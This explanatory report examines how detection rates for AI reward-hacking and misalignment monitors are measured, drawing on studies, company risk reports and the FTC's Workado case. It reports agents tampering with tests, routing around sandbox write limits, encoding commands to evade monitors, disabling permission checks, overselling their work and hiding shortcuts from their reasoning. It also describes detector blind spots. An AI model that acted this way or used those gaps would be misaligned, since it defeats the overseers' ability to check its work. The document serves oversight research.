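MALT counts a run as a hack if the agent attempted one, whether or not it worked. Jiang and colleagues labelled the same runs both ways. They recorded an attempt if the final files showed tampering with tests, hardcoded outputs or a similar shortcut. They recorded a success if the program also passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Their hacks were prompted, but the choice of definition matters for natural cases too. These are the counts for 15,200 test runs in which the agent could edit the tests:

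| What counts as a hack | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successful shortcuts only | 333 | 2.2% |
| All attempts, first version of the labels | 1,617 | 10.6% |
| All attempts, final version of the labels | 2,478 | 16.3% |

Counting attempts gives more than seven times as many hacks as counting successes. Three problems account for 80% of the successes, which therefore provide little evidence of how a detector would do on other problems.

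A detector can do well under one definition and fail under the other. One of the probes, trained to find successful shortcuts, had an AUROC of 0.927 for detecting them but 0.133 for detecting attempts, which is far worse than guessing. Failed attempts were labelled as clean in its training data, so it learned to give them low scores.

The better definition depends on what the labels are for. A benchmark operator checking for inflated scores needs to find successful cheating, while a developer who wants to know whether a model tries to cheat also needs to find failed attempts, because they are evidence of the same tendency.

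### Hacks that nobody looked for

The number of attempts counted in those 15,200 runs rose from 1,617 to 2,478, although the definition did not change. Jiang and colleagues first had a language model judge only the runs that passed the visible tests or changed the test files, and treated the rest as clean. An audit of the rest found failed attempts that this screen had missed. Judging every run in the affected groups added 8,413 hacks across the whole dataset.

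Under the first labels, about a third of the attempts in this test set counted as clean. A detector that caught all 861 of them would have had a measured false positive rate of at least 6%, and missing them would not have lowered its measured detection rate.

The verification bias that affects medical studies is especially hard to avoid with natural cases, because nobody knows in advance which runs are bad. Gabor and colleagues had people review the runs that a language model judge or a fixed rule had flagged, plus some borderline ones, 27 in all. They spot-checked some of the other runs and assumed the rest were clean.

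Human reviewers confirmed 12 hacks in 308 runs by OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. GPT-5 as a judge caught 10 of them, a sensitivity of 83%. The reviewers also confirmed three false alarms, which gives the 1% false positive rate. That rate is fairly reliable because people checked the flags. The sensitivity is much less reliable because it covers only hacks that at least one detector found. If every detector had missed six more hacks, GPT-5's sensitivity would be 10 out of 18, or 56%. Even if the detectors missed none, 12 cases give a confidence interval for sensitivity from about 55% to 95%.

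Gabor and colleagues think it unlikely that many hacks could pass both the visible and the held-out tests and also go undetected by the judge. This is plausible, but it covers only programs that pass the tests. Some of the hacks they found were in programs that failed the visible tests, for example because the agent had hardcoded only a few answers. More than half of Claude's programs on the clearly specified problems failed the visible tests. The held-out tests never flag such programs, so only the language model judges and the check for edited test files could catch a hack in one of them. Gabor and colleagues therefore call their hacking rates a lower bound.

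Gabor and colleagues also had to decide how to handle nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem statement. OpenAI's agent hardcoded answers on four of these nine problems and on only one of the other 145. Both of GPT-5's misses were on ambiguous problems, so excluding them raises its sensitivity from 83% to 100%. Gabor and colleagues report the two groups separately, so readers can see this effect. They classed two of the nine as ambiguous only while reviewing the runs. A less careful tester who excluded problems at that stage could remove a detector's mistakes from the results.

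### Whether a transcript is enough

Labellers usually decide by reading the transcript. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) argue that this often isn't enough. They selected 456 transcripts from more than 31,000 public runs, including natural and prompted hacks. The person who contributed a transcript proposed a label, three annotators reviewed it independently, and the researchers settled any disagreements. They labelled 314 of the transcripts (69%) as reward hacking, but this percentage, like the frequencies in MALT, is not a base rate.

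The annotators also used evidence from outside the transcripts, such as the grader's source code, the grading record and the environment's configuration. In one case, an agent lacked permission to write to the folder for graded answers. It found an unprotected control service in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and used the service to put its answer in the folder. The transcript shows the upload, but only the grading record shows that the grader rejected the file and gave a score of zero. Annotators could therefore label this run from the transcript alone if they counted attempts, but they would need the grading record if they counted only successes.

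Zheng and colleagues then gave a language model only the task, the transcript and the final score for a sample of hacked and clean runs, apparently 40 of each. The model missed 65% of the hacks, flagged 62.5% of the clean runs and labelled only 36% of all runs correctly. They conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough evidence to tell hacked runs from clean ones.

The test is good evidence that this judge, with these instructions, could not reproduce the annotators' labels, but it does not quite support that conclusion. A judge with no useful evidence should be right about half the time on an even mix of cases, and this one did worse. It may have applied a different standard from the annotators, or something in the transcripts may have misled it. METR's best monitors also worked from transcripts alone and caught 87% of reward hacks at a 5% false positive rate, though on different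 tasks.

Sandbagging is a clearer case of missing evidence. METR points out that a model underperforming skilfully could look just like a weaker model. Detecting this might require comparing the model's results across many tasks, because labelling a single transcript more carefully would not help.

### Agreement between judges

When nobody can establish the truth directly, researchers often report how well two labellers agree. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks with a planted shortcut. Agents were free to ignore the shortcut, which raised scores on public test data but did not help on hidden data. Two language model judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6% of them.

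Two judges would agree on some runs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond chance. Chance agreement is what they would reach if each kept their own flagging rate but picked runs at random. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Across all runs, kappa was 0.87.

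The judges agreed less on a task where the correct answers were coin flips, so that no honest method could reliably beat 50% accuracy. Claude flagged 49 of these 420 runs and GPT flagged 88, but only 41 were flagged by both. The judges gave the same verdict on 86.4% of runs, but kappa was only 0.52 because they would have agreed on about 72% by chance. GPT's sensitivity would be 84% if Claude's labels were the reference standard, and Claude's would be 47% if GPT's were.

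Even high agreement between the judges would not show that they were right, because they received the same evidence and instructions. On the coin-flip task, agents often used the public test answers to compare candidate models, which their instructions prohibited. The judges were told to count this as reward hacking only if it affected the submitted program. Two judges who followed that rule perfectly would agree that a run was clean if the submitted program was unaffected, but a user who counts attempts as reward hacking would consider both judges wrong.

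Prasad and colleagues also collected 31 human labels, mostly on difficult cases, from people who could not see the judges' verdicts. Removing the unclear cases left 25, and each judge matched the human label on 19 of them. The two judges agreed on 23 of the 25, but the human label differed from both on five of those 23, so five of each judge's six apparent errors were shared. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate the judges' overall accuracy. But it does suggest that their errors are far from independent, contrary to what latent class models usually assume.

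A third judge, GLM-5.2, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%. Its model family was not among the agents tested, so this agreement makes it less likely that the original judges were favouring agents from their own families. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes that all three judges make.

In the tasks scored by prediction error, the median gap between public and hidden scores was 1.005 for runs labelled as hacks and 0.012 for the others. Because the judges had seen the hidden scores before choosing their labels, Prasad and colleagues treat the gap as a check that the labels are coherent, not as independent validation.

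### Checking both flagged and cleared runs

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for correct answers that an agent did not reach legitimately. The detector traces each correct value to its source. If a value appears in no program output and in nothing the agent read, the agent may have made it up. A language model judge then votes three times on each unclear case, and the detector flags the case only if a majority of the votes support it.

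The researchers first reviewed every flagged run from two of the five agents in their main study and confirmed all 14 flags for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 49 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They also confirmed all 24 flags across five agents on a second benchmark. Because they found no errors in 87 flags, the rule of three puts the share of wrong flags below about 3.4%, if the runs are independent. This is good evidence about positive predictive value, although the reviewers were confirming flags rather than labelling runs blind, and it provides no information about misses.

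To look for misses, the researchers inserted the correct answer into runs the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 in which code the agent ran had written it. An agent could therefore usually avoid detection by making up an answer and having a script print it.

Pooling the two groups would give a sensitivity of 46% and hide this weakness. Inserting answers takes much less work than reading a large random sample of cleared runs. But inserted answers are planted cases, so they can't reveal kinds of natural hacks that the researchers didn't think to insert.

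### Runs without a verdict

Some runs get no verdict. Sediqin and colleagues flagged 25 of 97 Gemini 3.6 Flash runs for hacking, cleared 44 and could not assess 28, mostly because the agent had produced no output they could trace. They kept those 28 in the denominator and reported a hacking rate of 25.8%. Excluding them would give 36.2%.

Keeping the 28 unassessed runs in the denominator effectively counts them as clean, so 25.8% is the lowest possible rate given the other verdicts. If all 28 were hacks, the rate would be 54.6%. Sediqin and colleagues report the full range. Leaving the unassessed runs out would be reasonable if they resembled the others, but 27 of the 28 had failed the task.

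Undecided runs affect detection rates in the same way. Zheng and colleagues tested their own detector, which also uses records from the system that runs the benchmark, on 144 runs. They report 96% accuracy, excluding 18 runs on which the detector reached no verdict. Among 60 runs that replayed known hacks, it caught 50, missed two and left eight undecided. Its sensitivity is 96% without the undecided runs and 83% if they count as misses. The lower figure applies to a user who lets undecided runs through. A user who sends them all to a person for review may catch more hacks, but has to allow for the extra work.

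### What a label record should show

A detection rate is hard to interpret without a record of how the test cases got their labels. The record should state the definition, including whether failed attempts count, and cover these points:

- **Who labelled the cases.** It should give the number of people and models, and disclose any connection to the detector. Jiang and colleagues relied on a single annotator for their label audit, which they describe as a check on the labels and not a measurement of their error rate.
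- **Which cases they reviewed.** Readers need to know how the labellers found the bad cases and how many unflagged runs they read. "Reviewed and clean" and "presumed clean" should be separate categories, as they are in MALT.
- **What the labellers could see.** They should not see the detector's verdict or each other's labels before they decide. The record should also list the evidence they had, such as the agent's reasoning, the grader's code or the final score.
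- **How well they agreed.** Agreement should be measured before any discussion and reported separately for each kind of task, with the full counts. Kappa alone can mislead. In the study by Sediqin and colleagues, two annotators agreed on the severity of 36 out of 40 false claims by an agent, yet kappa was only 0.29. Almost all the claims were severe, so chance agreement was already 86%.
- **How they settled disputes.** The record should give the number of disputes, the person or rule that decided them, and the direction in which ties went. Sediqin and colleagues count a run as clean when the judge's votes don't produce a majority. This protects honest agents but can lower the measured rate of hacking.
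- **What happened to unclear cases.** The maker should report how many there were and give the detection rate with and without them. If the maker excluded any, the record should show whether that decision came before or after the detector's results were known.

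## Detection rates in live use

When a monitor runs on real traffic, people can check every flag, but nobody knows how many bad transcripts went unflagged. In *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026), OpenAI said it could not yet measure its monitor's misses with confidence.

That monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and could read whole conversations, including the agents' tool calls and written reasoning. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The monitor caught agents encoding commands to get them past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage, scheming or sandbagging.

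How reassuring that is depends on the monitor's miss rate, which OpenAI could not measure. A monitor with a 50% chance of catching each case of sabotage would miss all four of four cases about 6% of the time, so four cases could plausibly have gone undetected. If the chance were only 10%, the monitor would miss 28 out of 28 about as often, so even 28 cases could have gone undetected.

OpenAI's only evidence about misses was that the monitor had flagged every transcript that employees reported independently. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, objects that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose 100 bad transcripts are blatant and 400 are subtle, and the monitor catches all the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. If employees report only blatant cases, the monitor will have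 flagged every reported transcript, but its sensitivity will be 36%. The number of reports also matters. Even if the reports were a fair sample of all misbehaviour, flagging ten out of ten would only support a sensitivity above about 74%.

### From the agent to the reviewer

Bad behaviour in live use leads to a response only if the monitor receives the transcript, the monitor flags it, later filters keep the flag, and a human reviewer recognises the problem. Overall sensitivity is the product of four shares:

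overall sensitivity = coverage × flagging × survival × confirmation

Each share counts only the bad transcripts that got through the step before. With invented figures for 1,000 bad transcripts, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | Share that gets through | Bad transcripts left |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor receives the transcript | 80% | 800 |
| The monitor flags it | 90% | 720 |
| Later filters keep the flag | 75% | 540 |
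| A reviewer confirms it | 90% | 486 |

The developer could truthfully report that its monitor detects 90% of the bad transcripts it reads, although the whole system finds only 49% of all bad transcripts. A perfect monitor would raise the system's detection rate to only 54%. Filters that never discarded a bad transcript would raise it to 65%, but looser filters would also send more false alarms to the reviewers.

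GovAI's main criticism of Anthropic is that it published only the share of synthetic attacks that its monitors flagged. Synthetic attacks are planted cases of harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. Anthropic had not reported, for example, how many of the flagged transcripts passed the later filters and reached a person. GovAI asks developers to publish the missing figures. It knew of no company other than Anthropic and OpenAI that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

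Even a complete set of shares measured on planted attacks may not match live use, because synthetic attacks may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. The shares also have to come from the same attacks. If a developer tests the monitor on subtle attacks and the filters on blatant ones, multiplying the shares may not show how the system handles either kind.

### Traffic that no monitor reads

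Coverage is the easiest share to measure, because a developer can count what its monitors receive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a detailed description of how the company monitors its own use of its models. A security commentary on it, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists these rates for two monitors:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share sampled |
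|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removed false positives and sent about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers.

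If each call is sampled independently, the monitor has a 25% chance of reading a single bad call in the 25% group, and a 76% chance of reading at least one of five. In the 0.2% group, it has only an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 bad calls. The real chances may be higher, because a sampled prompt can also contain the agent's earlier actions. But sampling is still more likely to detect persistent misbehaviour than a single destructive command. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the group sampled at 0.2%.

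A monitor's coverage of traffic can also differ from its coverage of misbehaviour. The traffic that OpenAI's monitor did not cover, less than 0.1% of the total, came mainly from bespoke or local setups, where agents might behave worse than average. Even if misbehaviour were 100 times as common there, only about 9% of transcripts containing misbehaviour would go unmonitored. Coverage is therefore unlikely to be the main source of misses at 99.9%, but it almost certainly would be at a sampling rate of 0.2%.

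In one incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. No automated monitor covered any of these agents, so staff learned of the problem from the deletion. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

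A fault in the detector can have the same effect. For eleven months, a setting switched off Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological misuse on traffic from the outside workers who rate its models' answers. It also switched off the logging of flags, so this traffic would have produced no flags however much misuse it contained. Anthropic later ran a language model over the retained transcripts and found no concerning misuse, but that conclusion depends on the language model's miss rate.

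Outsiders who read only the public report may also overestimate the monitoring. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined the unredacted version, which includes weaknesses that Anthropic withheld from publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they write that the withheld examples made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

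Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change their conclusions. The review is good evidence that the published disclosures are incomplete, but it does not provide the missing detection rate.

Adversarial testers, who try to get misbehaviour past a monitor, have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's system, and the company has since fixed some of them.

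### Known incidents and other detectors

Nobody has a full list of real misbehaviour, so developers test their monitors against partial ones. In October 2026 OpenAI described tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current internal traffic. Replaying recorded incidents is a good way to check that a new version of a monitor still catches known misbehaviour. But an incident gets into the record only if a person or system noticed it, so a high score may be weak evidence that the monitor catches the kinds that go unnoticed.

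Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a large search of this kind, for cases in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a fourth. The first search had missed this incident because it overlooked the set of transcripts containing it.

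Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude reviewed in the second stage. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

Finding four out of four supports a sensitivity above about 47%, assuming the four are independent. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may count for less. The design of the first stage provides better evidence. An agent can't break into an outside system without connecting to it, and a connection would normally leave an address in the transcript, so there is good reason to expect few misses among the 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside. This reasoning doesn't show how many incidents Claude might have missed among the other 9.2 million.

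When the true labels are unknown, a tool can also be measured against a stronger detector. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding. They were looking for people misusing the model, but the measurement problem is the same. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

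The 78% is the share of the stronger classifier's flags that self-assessment also caught. The share of all harmful conversations it catches could be well above or below that. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier correctly flags 600 of them. Self-assessment catches 78% of those, or 468. It might catch anywhere from none to all of the other 400, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 47% to 87%.

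Zhang and colleagues also report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. If evaluators treat the stronger classifier's labels as the truth, a new detector can score worse for catching misuse that the classifier missed, because those correct flags count as false positives.

### How common misbehaviour is, and how many alarms follow

A developer needs to know how common misbehaviour is in real traffic to predict how many flags will be correct. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, estimated this for the research organisation Transluce from about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Language model judges looked for monitor evasion, where an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling, where it makes misleading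 claims about its work, such as declaring an unfinished task complete.

The judges marked a case as severe if the misbehaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as pushing unreviewed code directly into a live product. These are the rates of severe cases:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

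Transluce's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour is therefore a rate for the public sessions. With both groups combined, the rate is about 1.1% for each behaviour. The two groups differ in their users and projects, and perhaps in their agents, so the comparison can't show why their rates are so far apart. But it does show that developers should not assume a rate measured on someone else's traffic applies to their own.

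These rates are shares of sessions that a judge flagged, so they include the judge's mistakes. Transluce designed the judges to avoid false positives among severe cases, and results from its own sessions suggest that this worked. The flagged share of those 3,671 sessions rounds to 0.0%, which means at most one flag and puts the false positive rate there below about 0.13%. False alarms could explain much of the 1.9% rate in SWE-chat only if the public sessions contained far more honest work that looks like monitor evasion than Transluce's sessions did. Missed cases are harder to rule out, and if the judge caught only half of the severe ones, the true rate in SWE-chat would be nearly 4%.

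Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests on the MALT transcripts with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Trying to catch the remaining cases produced more and more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested were not feasible for uses that require catching nearly every case.

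A monitor's flags are less reliable in real traffic, where bad sessions are rare. At the 1.9% prevalence found in SWE-chat, a monitor that caught every bad session and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would be right in only 28% of its flags.

Hall and Thompson are more optimistic about using these models to estimate how common misbehaviour is on average, which does not require catching every case. Such estimates work well if misbehaviour is common or the developer knows the false positive rate very precisely.

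Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to review the logs when given METR's original instructions. Hall and Thompson suspected that different wording would have solved this. In a live system, a refusal leaves a transcript unread, so a developer should count it as missing coverage unless another monitor reads the transcript.

Summary scores from test sets with extra bad cases do not carry over to live traffic either. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) tested OpenAI's models as judges of ChatGPT conversations. The test set combined production traffic with conversations from human testers, and problems were more common in it than in production. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score than o3, which in turn beat o1. The ranking is useful because all three judged the same set, but the scores would differ in production. A judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a false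 positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.86 if half the cases are bad and 0.38 if 2% are.

### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Suppose a monitor scans a million transcripts and flags 10,000, and reviewers confirm 500 of those. The reviewers then check a random sample of 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged transcripts for misses and find none.

By the rule of three, up to about 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts could still be bad, which is 990 transcripts. The monitor would then have caught 500 out of 1,490. The audit therefore supports a sensitivity of only about 34% or more, even though the reviewers did not find a single miss. Larger samples give a better result:

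| Unflagged transcripts read, with no misses found | Bad transcripts that may remain | Sensitivity supported |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990 | 34% or more |
| 6,000 | 495 | 50% or more |
| 30,000 | 99 | 83% or more |
| 53,500 | 56 | 90% or more |

If the reviewers found even one bad transcript among the 3,000, the best estimate would be 330 misses in all and a sensitivity of 60%. The upper limit would be about 1,570 misses, which would lower the supported sensitivity to 24%.

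All these figures assume that the reviewers recognise every bad transcript they read. If they recognise only 80%, the first audit would be consistent with up to about 1,240 misses, and the sensitivity it supports would fall to 29%. Using a language model to read the transcripts makes larger samples practical, but it may miss the same bad transcripts as the monitor. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, without questioning it.

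Reviewers can find misses faster, and quickly show that a claimed rate is too high, by reading the most suspicious unflagged transcripts first. Suppose 50,000 of the 990,000 score just below the threshold. If reviewers read 2,000 of these at random and find eight bad ones, the whole group probably contains about 200. The monitor's sensitivity is then probably no higher than about 71%, since the remaining unflagged transcripts may also contain misses.

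A targeted audit is much less useful for showing that a detection rate is high. If the reviewers use their remaining 1,000 readings on the other 940,000 transcripts and find nothing, up to 2,820 of those could still be bad. With the random sample of 3,000, the upper limit was only 990. To support a claim of a high detection rate, a developer therefore needs a large random sample from all the unflagged traffic.

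The same trade-off applies to searches that start from users' reactions. Sheahan had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened. These were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Users appeared not to have noticed some of the problems, so this method can find cases that no complaint would reveal. But if, say, 5% of conversations show such a change of mood, they would contain only about 10% of all violations.

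For extremely rare incidents, even a huge random audit is not enough. Anthropic's first-stage scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten of them contained a serious incident, reviewers would have to read a random sample of about 122 million and find none. At that scale, a developer has to argue from the traces a serious incident would leave in the logs, and test that argument directly.

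An audit also covers only the traffic it samples from. If the monitor never received some transcripts, reviewers have to sample those separately, and if the developer kept no logs of them, reviewers can't sample them at all.

### When a measured rate expires

Retraining agents can unintentionally lower a monitor's detection rate. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this does not show that it took fewer of them, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

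A monitor that relies on written reasoning would be especially vulnerable to such a change. Suppose it catches 95% of the shortcuts a model discusses and 20% of those it does not mention. If the unmentioned share of all shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, the monitor's sensitivity would fall from 87% to 68%. It would probably also raise fewer flags, which the developer might take as a sign that the model had improved.

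This matters most for monitors that can see little besides an agent's reasoning. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue to a problem. The small detector that Belenky and colleagues trained depended on reasoning in this way, since it missed most hacks without it. A held-out test, by contrast, gives the same result whatever reasoning the agent wrote.

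OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning less useful to monitors. A training accident is therefore a reason to measure the detection rate again, but not proof that the rate has fallen.

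Deliberately using a monitor in training carries a similar risk. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier for higher-risk reinforcement learning, a form of training in which models practise tasks for rewards. The company modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. Tests on older transcripts can't show whether that worked, because any learned evasion would appear in the models trained afterwards.

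Changes to the monitoring system can make an old figure too low. Anthropic's risk report covered the period up to July 2026. By the end of August, the company had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, so the sampling rates in the report no longer described the whole system. OpenAI likewise reported in October that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Sheahan's results suggest that replacing the judge with a more capable model can also improve detection.

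Replaying old incidents is a sensible test after a change to the monitor, because the transcripts stay the same and any difference in the result comes from the monitor. The test is useless after a change to the agents, because it would give the same result as before even if the new agents had stopped mentioning their shortcuts.

The developer instead needs new examples of misbehaviour by the new agents, found without using the monitor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 87% to 68%, it would need about 72 independent examples from the old agents and 72 from the new ones. If 2% of transcripts contain misbehaviour, the developer would have to read about 3,600 randomly chosen transcripts to find 72 examples. Held-out tests or other checks can find examples faster, but only of the kinds of misbehaviour that those checks can detect.

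## What regulators require behind a performance claim

Checking whether an old detection rate still holds is expensive, so a seller may prefer to keep quoting it. Advertising law in the United States limits this by requiring a company to have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, before it makes a factual claim about its product.

As far as public records show, no regulator has acted over a claim that a tool detects reward hacking or other misaligned behaviour. The closest guides are cases against companies that sold a detector of AI-written text, a weapon scanner, face recognition software and a tool that summarises medical records.

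### A reasonable basis before the claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. In a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer, the FTC warned that making an advertising claim about a product without a "reasonable basis" for it would break this law. As the law review note *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* explains, this applies even if the claim is true.

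In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1984) gave the reasoning. An objective claim implies that the seller has good grounds for it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew that the seller had none. How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on six factors:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
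- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

These are called the Pfizer factors because the statement took them largely from that case, according to BBB National Programs' *Politics Aside, Advertising Gains Guidance on Deception and Substantiation in the 1980s*.

For an AI monitor, the factors conflict. A false claim could lead a customer to leave a dangerous agent unsupervised, which favours a demanding standard. Cost favours a lower one, since showing that false alarms are rare takes thousands of clean transcripts. The last factor is the hardest to apply because experts have not agreed on how to test these tools.

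Evidence gathered after a claim is made does not undo the violation. If a vendor advertises a 90% detection rate in March and first tests it in June, the vendor broke the rule in March, even if the tool detects 90% in the June test. The FTC may still consider the June test when deciding whether a case is worth bringing or how broad an order should be. It may also use later evidence to judge whether apparent gaps in the earlier evidence matter.

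### Why a number needs matching evidence

An advertisement can also state or imply how much evidence the seller has. If it says "tests prove", the FTC expects the seller to have tests that prove the claim. If it only implies evidence, the seller needs the amount and type the advertisement conveys to buyers.

A precise figure such as 98.3% implies that somebody measured it, and buyers may reasonably assume that the test used material like their own. The seller needs evidence for that interpretation too, because the rule covers every reasonable interpretation of a claim, including ones the seller did not intend. A company that has tested its monitor only on prompted reward hacks can say so and quote the result. But if it claims that the monitor "detects 90% of reward hacking", a buyer could reasonably take that to include unprompted hacks by the buyer's own agents.

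Recent FTC orders require "competent and reliable evidence", defined as tests or other evidence that qualified people produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The definition does not specify a measure or a minimum sample size. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how the model was trained and tested.

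### Workado's text detector

The closest precedent for a misalignment detector is a tool that claimed to tell AI-written text from human writing. Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold it mainly to marketers and other writers. It highlighted each sentence in red, orange or green according to how likely the sentence was to be AI-generated. Limited use was free, and from September 2023 to August 2024 the company also sold unlimited use for $49 a month.

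According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised that the tool could predict with 98.3% accuracy whether text came from a person or an AI system such as ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Bard. Workado also said that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

Workado's tool ran on a model that two Norwegian students had built for an undergraduate thesis and put online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. Workado did not test the tool on marketing copy or other everyday writing. It relied on the students' published results for academic text, although the students had also published much worse results for other text.

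The students' own page, Sivesind and Winje's *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives the academic results. The figures for general text come from the FTC's complaint:

| Test material | Accuracy | AI-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | about 3% |
| General text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% | about 4% |

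The last column can be calculated from the other two if half the texts in each test were written by humans and both figures for general text come from the same test.

The academic test used 3,000 abstracts, enough to estimate accuracy precisely, with a 95% confidence interval from about 97.7% to 98.7%. Accuracy fell by about 24 points on a different kind of text, a drop no one could have predicted from that interval.

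The students also trained detectors on a mixture of abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The best of these had an F1 score of 99.3% on the combined test set but only 82.9% on the abstracts. Even if Workado had chosen a model with broader training, it would still have needed to test the model on each kind of text its customers submitted.

The FTC's April 2025 announcement gives 53% as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general text, when it is actually the tool's sensitivity, the share of AI-written text it detected. The announcement also quotes an official who said the tool "did no better than a coin toss", but a coin toss would flag half of all human writing, and the tool apparently flagged about 4%. The complaint makes the coin-toss comparison only for users who want to know whether their AI-written text would be detected. The case doesn't depend on the announcement's mistake, because the tool's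 74.5% accuracy is also far below the advertised figure.

Workado settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 prohibits the company from making any claim about how well its products detect AI-generated content without competent and reliable evidence. That evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness", and Workado must have it each time it repeats the claim. A seller under such an order could not keep quoting a test of an old version if experts would no longer consider the test relevant.

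The order also lists the records that Workado must keep about any test it relies on:

- the test protocol, with the reasons for choosing its methods and measures
- the test data, their sources and the share of cases in each class
- any processing of the test data, and how it differed from the processing of the training data
- the steps taken to keep training and test data from overlapping
- the reasons why the test data suit the product's expected use
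- the statistical analysis, including confusion matrices, which are tables of correct and incorrect verdicts like the four counts for the invented detector

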